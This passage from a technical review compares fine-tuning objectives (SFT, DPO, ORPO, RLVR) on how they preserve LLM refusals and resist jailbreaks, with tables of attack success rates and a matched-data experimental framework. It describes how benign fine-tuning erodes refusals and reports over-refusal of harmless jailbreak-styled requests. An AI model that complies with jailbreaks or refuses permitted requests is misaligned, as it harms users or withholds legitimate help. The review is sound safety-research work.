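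But the preference data did include harmful requests. Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to find them, and without them E-DPO would have been identical to DPO. The plain DPO model trained on the same prompts. If the preferred responses to the harmful ones were often refusals, the data would have taught some safety even though the dataset was a general one. The drop in attack success may therefore have come from safety data rather than the DPO loss, but there is no SFT model trained on the preferred responses to test this against.

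E-DPO's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, which shows the best of the four versions of the reminder that the team tried. With the worst version, the HarmBench average was 41.9%, almost the same as for plain DPO.

The starting points may also help explain why DPO lowered refusal in the OLMo 2 branches but lowered attack success here. The branches refused nearly 90% of harmful requests after SFT, so their refusal rate could fall a long way. The checkpoint that Su and colleagues started from already complied with almost a third of HarmBench's plain requests. A few refusals in a preference dataset could improve a model like that while doing little to preserve refusal in a more cautious one. The two experiments used different models, tests and judges, so this explanation is a guess.

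### RLVR compared with SFT

RLVR might be less likely to disturb refusals, because its rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR preserves safety where SFT loses it, and supports this with theory and tests on Qwen2.5 models.

In the theory, a model first settles on a path $r$, which is a general pattern for its response, and then writes the response. Let $g_x(r)$ be the chance that a response on this path is correct, and $s_x(r)$ the chance that it is safe. The best policy under RLVR with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight, $w_x(r) = e^{\,g_x(r)/\beta}$, and rescales the results to sum to one. The chance of a safe response to prompt $x$ then changes by

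$$\Delta_x = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(s_x(R),\, w_x(R)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w_x(R)\big]}$$

where $R$ is a path drawn at random from the starting model. If the safe paths are no more or less likely to be correct than the others, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. A harmful request usually has no answer that a program can check. All paths then earn the same reward, and the formula predicts no change in how the model responds to that request.

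This argument treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on arithmetic can change its response to a request for a weapon. Lu and colleagues observed this in their OLMo 2 branches. They trained the SFT checkpoints to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. The web-text and safety-text branches both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. With a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. RLVR can thus erode refusal in a small model even when none of its prompts relate to harm.

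Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful instructions before and after training. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT. The table shows results for the largest set, which has 1,000 instructions.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
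| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
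| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

On this set, harmful responses became more common in four of the six RLVR models, including all three that began as instruction-tuned models. The RLVR average fell only because of large improvements in two copies of a mathematics model that had answered most harmful instructions before this training. In the 32B model, the rate rose by 5.8 points, well beyond sampling error, although its rates on the four smaller sets barely changed. Overall, these results suggest that RLVR did some damage, but much less than SFT.

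The SFT and RLVR models were trained on different responses, so even the smaller damage is hard to attribute to the training objective. Other teams had already released both SFT models, each trained on its team's own collection of worked reasoning. Cho and colleagues trained the 32B RLVR model themselves, using answers it generated to mathematics problems. The SFT and RLVR models therefore differed in prompts, the source of the responses, the amount of training and the developer. The two SFT models also differed from each other by almost 23 points, more than the gap between OpenThinker and the RLVR model.

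The test format may also have favoured RLVR. Every safety test used a minimal template that asked for step-by-step thinking, and the team had used the same template for its RLVR training.

Learning from its own answers may keep an RLVR model safe, because it was already likely to write those answers and so its weights change less. To test this, a team could run SFT on the starting model's own correct answers to the same problems. If the SFT model stayed as safe as the RLVR model, the source of the responses would be the better explanation.

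### Six objectives on benign tasks

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying the objective alone. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on four kinds of ordinary task: school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. For each kind of task, they compared six objectives, keeping the model, learning rate and number of training tokens the same. They then tested the fine-tuned models with five simple jailbreaks based on wording, such as role play and translation.

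SFT and DPO were two of the six. A third was SFT with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour in front of each prompt, and inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model learns to link such behaviour to the request. The last, ORPO, combines imitation with a preference term:

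$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

Vennemeyer and colleagues give this form, with $\lambda$ set to 0.05. The model learns to write the preferred response $y_w$, as in SFT, and also to make it more likely than the rejected response $y_l$.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference to attack success. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success had risen fastest under SFT and DPO and stayed lowest under ORPO. Results across five models followed a similar pattern. At 25,000 tokens, they depended mostly on the model. Differences between objectives began to appear by 100,000 tokens, although the choice of model still mattered more, and by 400,000 the results had started to group by objective. Personality traits such as narcissism, tested separately,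 took even more training to change. They shifted clearly at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not under ORPO or the KL penalty.

The objectives differ less clearly when attack success rates are averaged over all budgets. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on school mathematics, ORPO had the lowest rate at 6.8%, followed by SFT at 8.5% and DPO at 9.1%. The KL penalty, which the team describes as protective, had the highest at 11.5%. On the other three tasks, all six objectives had rates between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points. These averages include small budgets, so they will understate a difference that emerges at larger ones. Still, they offer little support for a general ranking of objectives beyond ORPO's lead on one task.

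Models trained on the same number of tokens did not learn the task equally well. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the test problems and had an attack success rate of 8.7%, while the inoculation-prompting model solved 73.5% and had a rate of 9.3%. ORPO may have kept the model safer partly by changing it less. The arithmetic experiment with the OLMo 2 branches avoided this problem because both branches had learned the task to the same level when the team measured their refusals.

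The training data also differed. DPO and ORPO need a rejected response for every prompt, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected ones. SFT on the same tasks did not use these examples. ORPO's advantage over SFT could therefore come from its objective or from the unsafe responses it trained the model to avoid, which count as safety data even though the prompts are benign.

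The comparison between ORPO and DPO is more informative. Both had unsafe rejected responses, but only ORPO stayed robust on the mathematics task, so examples of what to avoid were evidently not enough by themselves. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's imitation term keeps the model close to good responses, while DPO lets the probabilities of both responses shift as long as the preferred one ranks higher. The DPO loss printed in their paper also lacks the usual comparison with the starting model. If their code also omits it, their DPO models were less constrained to stay close to the starting model than in standard DPO, which may not show the same steep rise in attack success.

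## Choosing the question and matching the data

In the comparison by Vennemeyer and colleagues, DPO and ORPO trained on rejected responses that SFT never saw. Whether this is a problem depends on the question. A developer choosing between two ready-made recipes needs to know the recipe effect, the difference in robustness between two complete training recipes, including their data. A researcher studying what preference training itself adds needs to know the objective effect, the difference in robustness when only the training objective changes and the data stay fixed.

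Both questions are legitimate, but they need different experiments. To measure a recipe effect, a team should let each recipe keep the data people would use with it. Removing the safety pairs from a DPO recipe to match SFT would measure a recipe nobody plans to use. To measure an objective effect, the team has to give both methods the same data, even if one would never get that data in practice. Comparisons of finished models, such as those of Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna, measure recipe effects.

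### Splitting the difference between two checkpoints

Let $Y(m,d)$ be the ASR of a checkpoint after training with method $m$ on data $d$, with everything else about the training unchanged. Write $d=S$ for data that include safety examples and $d=0$ for data that don't. A typical published comparison reports only $Y(\text{SFT},0)$ and $Y(\text{DPO},S)$. Adding and subtracting $Y(\text{SFT},S)$ splits the difference between them into two parts:

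$$Y(\text{SFT},0)-Y(\text{DPO},S)=\underbrace{\big[Y(\text{SFT},0)-Y(\text{SFT},S)\big]}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\big[Y(\text{SFT},S)-Y(\text{DPO},S)\big]}_{\text{method}}$$

This equation changes the data first and the method afterwards. Changing the method first is just as valid:

$$Y(\text{SFT},0)-Y(\text{DPO},S)=\underbrace{\big[Y(\text{SFT},0)-Y(\text{DPO},0)\big]}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{\big[Y(\text{DPO},0)-Y(\text{DPO},S)\big]}_{\text{data}}$$

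The two splits can disagree. The ASRs in this table are invented to show how.

| Method | No safety data | With safety data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 25% |
| DPO | 65% | 20% |

The raw gap in ASR between SFT without safety data and DPO with it is 40 points. If we change the data first, ASR falls from 60% to 25%, and changing the method then lowers it to 20%, so the data accounts for 35 points of the reduction and the method for 5. If we change the method first, ASR rises from 60% to 65%, and adding the safety data then lowers it to 20%, so the method accounts for −5 points and the data for 45.

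Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the effect of the method depends on the data, which is called an interaction. In this example, DPO is 5 points worse than SFT without safety data and 5 points better with it, an interaction of 10 points. Averaging the two splits would attribute 40 points to the data and none to the method, which would hide that the choice of method matters in both columns.

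An interaction like this could easily happen, since DPO on general pairs weakened refusals in the OLMo 2 branches, and DPO on safety pairs might do the opposite. The 65% matters to a developer about to run DPO on helpfulness data, and the 20% matters to one who has good safety pairs. A team that left out the cell for DPO without safety data would attribute 35 points to data and 5 to method, and would miss that DPO can make a model less robust.

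All four cells should start from the same checkpoint and use datasets of the same size. Deleting the safety rows would also reduce the amount of training, so the team should replace them with ordinary rows.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) fills in a table of this kind for a counting task unrelated to safety. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which here means SFT on the model's own answers that a program marked correct. With easy prompts, fine-tuning reached 65.9% accuracy and GRPO 74.3%. With prompts of mixed difficulty, they reached 69.6% and 78.8%. The raw gap between fine-tuning on easy prompts and GRPO on mixed ones is 12.9 points. Changing the data first attributes 3.7 points to data and 9.2 to method, while changing the method first attributes 4.5 to data and 8.4 to method. Either split is a fair summary because the interaction is under one point, but Chaudhry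 had to train all four kinds of model to establish that.

### The same starting checkpoint and the same prompts

If all arms of the comparison start from the same SFT checkpoint, the SFT arm needs another round of SFT so that every arm gets the same amount of training.

The result may still apply only to that starting checkpoint. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT on one safety dataset, STAR-1, improved a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek much more than Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, whose safety score rose by only 0.02. The paper attributes the difference to STAR-1's text being closer to what DeepSeek-derived models already write. If so, the same data can be much more effective safety training for one model than for another, and a team should repeat its comparison on at least one other model family before generalising.

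The training prompts should also match. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason about safety before they answer. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with more SFT, a variant of DPO or reinforcement learning. Each arm used the same prompts and a similar amount of computation, and the team repeated the comparison with five different proportions of harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

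That is much closer matching than most comparisons have, but the responses still differed. The SFT arm imitated eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, apparently without filtering out the bad ones. The reinforcement-learning arm learned from its own answers, with a safety score for each answer to a harmful prompt. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the recipe as a whole than for the training objective alone.

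Matching the prompts also doesn't give each prompt equal weight in the training data. In Chaudhry's experiment, both methods used the same 100 prompts, about a third of them hard. But the model rarely solved the hard ones, so only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers kept for fine-tuning came from them, and five prompts contributed no answers. The same thing would happen in a safety experiment that kept only a model's safe replies. Most would be replies to plain harmful requests that the model already refused, and few to the jailbreaks that usually worked. A team should therefore count the training examples for each type of attack after filtering.

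### The same preferred responses, from the same source

When DPO is one of the methods, the simplest way to match responses is to run SFT on the preferred response from each pair. The preferred responses have to be worth imitating, which is doubtful for many in HH-RLHF. Their source also matters. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of source in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* by changing where the refusals came from while still training with the SFT loss.

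Their main method trains a model to ignore the jailbreak around a request. The model first refuses the plain harmful request, and SFT then trains it to give the same refusal when the request comes inside a jailbreak. The team kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when jailbroken, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. A second version, which they call stale data, uses refusals from the previous generation of models (Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

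They also trained models with DPO. The preferred response was the model's own refusal of the plain request, and the rejected one was its own answer to the jailbroken request. DPO therefore used the same prompts and preferred responses as the version of SFT that trained on the model's own refusals. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | SFT, older model's refusals | SFT, own refusals | DPO, own refusals |
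|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 3.9% | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

For Gemma 3 4B, whether DPO looks better or worse than SFT depends on the source of the refusals. DPO looks 17 points worse if the SFT data come from Gemma 2, and 13 points better if both methods use Gemma 3 4B's own refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO looks almost 8 points better when SFT uses the older model's refusals, but the two methods are about equal when their responses match. A team that used an existing refusal dataset for SFT and generated new pairs for DPO could have concluded that DPO was better or worse than SFT, depending on the model.

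The two versions of SFT differ partly in how cautious they make the model. Irpan and colleagues also tested harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Gemma 3 4B answered 81.9% of them after training on the older model's refusals and 92.4% after training on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, answering 87.5% after training on the older model's refusals and 73.1% after training on its own. For both models, the version that resisted more jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests. The set has only 105 requests, but the differences are large.

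The team had expected old responses to weaken the models, but the evidence on jailbreaks was mixed. The evidence was clearer for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. SFT on responses from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU from 90.3% to 66.4%. The age of the data may matter less than how far the older model's answers fall short of the new model's. Irpan and colleagues also generated the stale dataset with the older model, so if they filtered it by that model's behaviour, the ablation would have changed the requests as well as the refusals.

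### The same information about bad responses

If the question is whether the DPO loss uses a dataset better than the SFT loss does, the SFT arm needs both the preferred and rejected responses.

One way to give SFT the same data as DPO is to train on both responses in each preference pair, with a control token that labels each response as good or bad, much as in conditional fine-tuning. The loss is still the ordinary SFT loss. At test time, the team always supplies the "good" token.

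The other way is to add an unlikelihood term, which penalises the model for giving high probability to the tokens of the rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the model assigns high probability to the next token of the rejected response, $1-\pi_\theta$ is close to zero and the loss is large. Adding the penalty changes the SFT objective, so the comparison is no longer between plain SFT and DPO. But it helps show whether DPO's particular formula matters or whether any method of making bad responses less likely would suffice.

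Neither method is sure to work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a study of robot policies, includes an SFT arm with good and bad labels that didn't match DPO's safety. But the good and bad labels differed by only two percentage points in the share of runs where the robot completed its task unsafely, so the model had barely learned what they meant. Anyone who adds such labels as control tokens should check that the bad label produces worse behaviour before attributing the remaining gap to DPO's loss.

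Training a model to make bad responses less likely can also be unstable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried raising the likelihood of correct answers and lowering that of incorrect ones, but found this unstable and used SimPO, a preference loss, instead. Irpan and colleagues tried a method that learns only from harmful responses and couldn't get it to work well, even after much tuning. If an experimental arm trained this way fails, that is only weak evidence that the information in rejected responses is useless.

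### The same amount of training

Two training methods can use equal amounts of data by one measure and very unequal amounts by another. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. The team then tried four ways of matching the SFT data to the reinforcement learning data.

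| What the SFT data matched | Number of SFT examples | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with one correct answer each | about 15,000 | well below reinforcement learning |
| Prompts solved at least once during reinforcement learning | about 10,000 | better than with all prompts |
| Number of correct answers to each prompt | about 39,000 | slightly below reinforcement learning |
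| Number of answers to each prompt, right or wrong | about 138,000 | level with reinforcement learning or better |

Reinforcement learning generalised much better than SFT under the loosest standard for matching the data, but the advantage disappeared under the strictest. The phrase "used the same data" could describe any row of this table, so it doesn't tell readers how closely the data were matched.

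To reach 138,000 examples for the strictest match, Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results and trained the model to imitate them. This helped, possibly because the reasoning in those answers was partly correct. Matching this strictly would be a bad idea in a safety experiment, because imitating harmful replies would teach the model to comply with harmful requests. The experiment would have to label those replies with a control token or penalise them.

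Tokens and updates are harder to match than the number of examples. In Chaudhry's comparison on easy prompts, both methods had the same budget of 19,200 sampled answers. Fine-tuning then made several passes over the correct ones, for a total of 47.2 million tokens and 6,920 updates, while GRPO used 12.4 million tokens and 300 updates. Cutting fine-tuning to 300 updates might have left the model undertrained. Where budgets can't be equal, it is best to report all of them and check whether ASR is still changing at the end of training. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, a version of DPO that balanced its examples across tasks was safer than another version, at 90.8% against 87.5%, but it also trained for twice as many steps, so the paper doesn't attribute the gain to the balancing.

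Tuning effort can bias a comparison as much as data can, because researchers tend to put more work into the method they propose. To counter this, Chaudhry put more effort into tuning the method expected to lose. Fine-tuning got 27 trial runs to find good settings, while GRPO got one published recipe with little adjustment. GRPO still won by 8 to 11 points, so poor tuning of the baseline could not be the reason.

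Some researchers would rather compare models that have moved equally far from their starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this distance on the prompts of the new task:

$$D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. In their experiments, the distance predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities, whichever method had trained it. A curve through the results explained 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in language models.

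*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. Pooling tasks with very different distances may have weakened the correlation, but distance also failed to predict forgetting within a single task. When one Llama model was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on another model's answers moved it further than SFT on its own answers, yet caused less forgetting. Comparing models at equal distance is therefore a useful extra check, but it doesn't guarantee that their side effects are equal. It can also remove the effect under study, because an objective that protects refusals by keeping the model close to its starting point will look useless if models are compared only at equal distances. Plotting ASR against distance for several checkpoints from each arm avoids having to choose a single point.

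### When the method writes its own data

Reinforcement learning can't have exactly the same data as SFT on a fixed dataset, because its responses are on-policy. The developer chooses the prompts, the reward model and the starting checkpoint in advance and could have given the same ones to another method, so any study of the objective should match them. The responses are produced by the method itself, so their effect is part of the method's effect.

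A comparison of whole training recipes should let reinforcement learning use fresh responses, sampled from the model as it trains, even if SFT uses older ones. Fresh responses may be part of how reinforcement learning improves robustness, so forcing it to use old ones can hide its effect. A researcher who wants to know only whether the loss matters does need to separate it from the responses, and can do so by training SFT on responses that are also fresh, or nearly so.

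Several teams have done this, mostly for abilities other than safety. Chen and colleagues studied forgetting, which includes the erosion of refusals. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in score on others, including two safety datasets. Training Llama 3.1 8B to follow precise instructions lowered its average score on the other tasks by 27.8 points with SFT on a larger model's answers, and by 3.4 points with GRPO.

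To find the cause, they removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which changed little in most cases. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt, also caused little forgetting. The arithmetic result is weak evidence because REINFORCE learned far less than GRPO on that task, and a model that learns little tends to forget less. The general-knowledge result is stronger evidence because REINFORCE gained 8.6 points and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

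SFT caused much less forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers that the model had written only once, before training, weren't enough to produce this reduction. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, rather than the rest of the algorithm, explain most of reinforcement learning's advantage in forgetting. They average the safety datasets with the other tasks, so the size of the effect on refusals alone is unclear. On-policy data don't always preserve refusals, since GRPO on arithmetic reduced them in the small OLMo 2 branches that Lu and colleagues trained.

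Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing four training methods on science questions. The methods varied in whether they used fresh or fixed responses and whether they pushed the model away from wrong answers. Both methods with fresh responses preserved earlier abilities better than both methods with fixed ones, and using wrong answers made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that rejected responses protect a model's existing behaviour. Ordinary DPO learns from fixed pairs, so on this evidence it should cause about as much forgetting as SFT.

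The findings conflict on whether fresh responses help a model learn something new, which is closer to teaching it to resist a new jailbreak. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept the SFT loss and changed only whether the responses were fresh. Fresh responses quickly shortened the model's reasoning without reducing accuracy, while a fixed set shortened it only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy. But when Chaudhry refreshed the fine-tuning data over three rounds, this closed only 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. GRPO refreshed its responses 300 times, so more rounds might have closed more of the gap. The rest may come from GRPO's use of failed answers.

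Hou and colleagues did close the gap, but the SFT answers in their experiments came either from a larger model or from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained. Chaudhry's came from the base model and its own fine-tuned successors. When SFT on the output of an RL-trained model does as well as reinforcement learning, as it also did in a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, the result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that SFT could have achieved the same result without the data reinforcement learning produced. A developer who copies the SFT step would still have to do the RL run or get its output from someone else.

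Two safety studies from 2026 come close to isolating the effect of on-policy data, but both change the loss at the same time. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* compares three kinds of safety training on prompts from one source: imitating another model's responses, imitating the model's own responses, and learning from fresh responses generated during training. Results improved at each step. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the response source fairly well. The third also replaces imitation with per-token scores from a copy of the model that sees extra guidance, so its gain could come from the fresh responses, the new loss, or both.

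*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) makes the same two changes to the method of Irpan and colleagues. During training, the model writes its own answer to the jailbroken request instead of imitating a stored refusal. A frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. The stored-refusal and on-policy versions were almost equally robust against a fixed set of jailbreaks. When an attacking model trained against each version separately, it succeeded on about 12% of new requests against the stored-refusal version of Qwen3-4B and on none against the on-policy version. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were about 4% and 1%.

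Such a gap is a good reason to prefer the on-policy recipe, at least on these models. To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of where the responses come from, the team would need two more arms. One would imitate new refusals written by the current model at each pass, and the other would score stored responses token by token. The four arms would form another four-cell table, and the same arithmetic would show how much each factor contributes and whether they interact.

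## What comparisons with matched safety data have found

In most experiments that used safety data for both SFT and another training method, the other method produced the more robust model. Its lead ranged from less than one percentage point to about 40, but the largest lead came from a comparison with poorly matched data. DPO's advantage over SFT seems to depend on the preference pairs. In one experiment, it was large when the rejected responses were plainly harmful and close to zero when the preferred and rejected responses were probably very similar.

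### How the training objectives differ

SFT and DPO change a model's weights differently even when both train on the same prompt and preferred response. The SFT loss on a single training example is $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, so each step moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which makes the preferred response more likely.

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the margin between the two responses' scores. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The frozen starting model drops out of the gradient because its probabilities never change. Each step therefore moves the weights in the direction

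$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived this gradient when they introduced DPO. The part in brackets raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the first step and shrinks as the margin grows, to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4.

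If the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same, their gradients nearly cancel and DPO changes the model little. This doesn't affect SFT, which doesn't use the rejected response. The size of a DPO update also depends on the margin between the two responses, not on how likely the refusal is. DPO can therefore almost stop updating the model on a pair once the rejected response has become much less likely than it was, even if the model still rarely refuses.

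DPO and SFT also differ in how they affect harmful answers outside the preference pair. Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a harmful request: a refusal and two harmful answers, one of which is the rejected response in the pair. Each reply has its own score, and the model converts the scores to probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The table compares an SFT step and a DPO step that both raise the refusal's score by 1. The SFT step lowers both harmful answers' scores by 0.5, in proportion to their probabilities. The DPO step lowers the rejected answer's score by 1 and leaves the other harmful answer's score unchanged.

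| Reply | Before | After the SFT step | After the DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Harmful answer in the pair | 45% | 33% | 19% |
| Other harmful answer | 45% | 33% | 51% |

DPO has made the other harmful answer more likely, though more steps would reverse this as the refusal's score kept rising. In a real network, similar replies also depend on the same weights rather than having separate scores, so making one harmful answer less likely will often make others like it less likely too. This is the main reason to hope that DPO generalises from its rejected responses, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

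Reinforcement learning is closer to SFT here than it may seem. If the reward is 1 for the refusal and 0 for anything else, the average reward is simply the probability of refusing, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

This is the SFT direction multiplied by the current probability of refusing. In the example, reinforcement learning would update the model in the same direction as SFT, but a tenth as strongly. If a jailbreak works every time, the model never writes a refusal for the algorithm to reward, so it learns nothing from that request. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of samples, which strengthens the signal from rare refusals but provides no signal if every sample complies. Any advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT would then have to come from something else, such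 as learning from the model's own refusals instead of someone else's.

### DPO after SFT on the same data

In *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) trained Alpaca, an early chat model with 7 billion parameters, separately on two datasets. For each, they ran SFT until the loss stopped improving, then DPO. Each dataset had 9,000 examples, half about safety and half about ordinary helpfulness. One was a sample of HH-RLHF.

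To build the other dataset, SI, the team collected harmful text that people had written, such as hate speech and Reddit posts about illegal activities, and trained a model to write a request that each text would answer. The harmful text became the rejected response, and a reply from GPT-4 became the preferred one. For the helpful half, they used ordinary Alpaca instructions, with the Alpaca answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen safe reply from the other half as the rejected one. Since many of those safe replies were refusals, training on these pairs also taught models not to refuse ordinary requests.

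The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged safe, on 300 prompts from each of three sources.

| Training | HH-RLHF prompts | BeaverTails prompts | SI prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 48.0% | 53.0% | 17.7% | 39.6% |
| SFT on HH-RLHF | 85.0% | 80.7% | 47.0% | 70.9% |
| SFT, then DPO on HH-RLHF | 86.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% | 71.8% |
| SFT on SI | 79.7% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
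| SFT, then DPO on SI | 94.7% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 85.9% |

On HH-RLHF, DPO changed the result by 0.9 points, or about eight of the 900 prompts, which could easily be chance. On SI, it added 17.1 points, with gains of about 15 points on each of the two prompt sets from other sources. Shi and colleagues suspect that the two responses in many HH-RLHF pairs came from the same model and were too similar to provide a strong training signal. The DPO gradient supports this explanation, because the contributions of two similar responses nearly cancel.

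SFT still accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average by 29.2 points on SI and 31.3 on HH-RLHF. When the team replaced GPT-4's replies, the preferred responses in SI, with one fixed refusal sentence, the same recipe produced 95.0% safe replies instead of 85.9%. That 9-point gain came from the data alone and is about half as large as the gain from adding DPO.

The DPO models had more training than the SFT models. This matters less than usual because the team had already run SFT until it stopped helping, but they had no model with a second round of SFT to confirm that more wouldn't help. They also tested the models on harmful requests but ran no automatic attacks, so the DPO models' gain may not carry over to jailbreaks.

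These results help interpret the 1.3-billion-parameter control by Meade and colleagues, in which DPO on HH-RLHF was no better than SFT. They suspected that their model was too small, but DPO on the same dataset added almost nothing to a model more than five times as large, so weak preference pairs are a more likely explanation. Repeating the control on pairs with a clearly safe and a clearly unsafe response would be a better test of DPO.

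Irpan and colleagues used pairs of that kind to compare DPO with SFT on a model's own refusals. DPO did better on both Gemma models and about as well on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This experiment matched the SFT and DPO data more closely than any other that tested jailbreaks, and DPO's advantage was moderate and depended on the model.

DPO can also change how a model refuses without changing how often it answers harmful requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a West African language. They translated 10,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and had people correct 3,000 of them. Each DPO model started from the SFT model trained on the same set of examples. The quality score in the table measures how well the model wrote its refusals in Hausa, from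 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Every model refused every harmful request, so the test could not show a safety gain. The original model's perfect score is mostly due to its poor Hausa, since its responses often didn't address the request.

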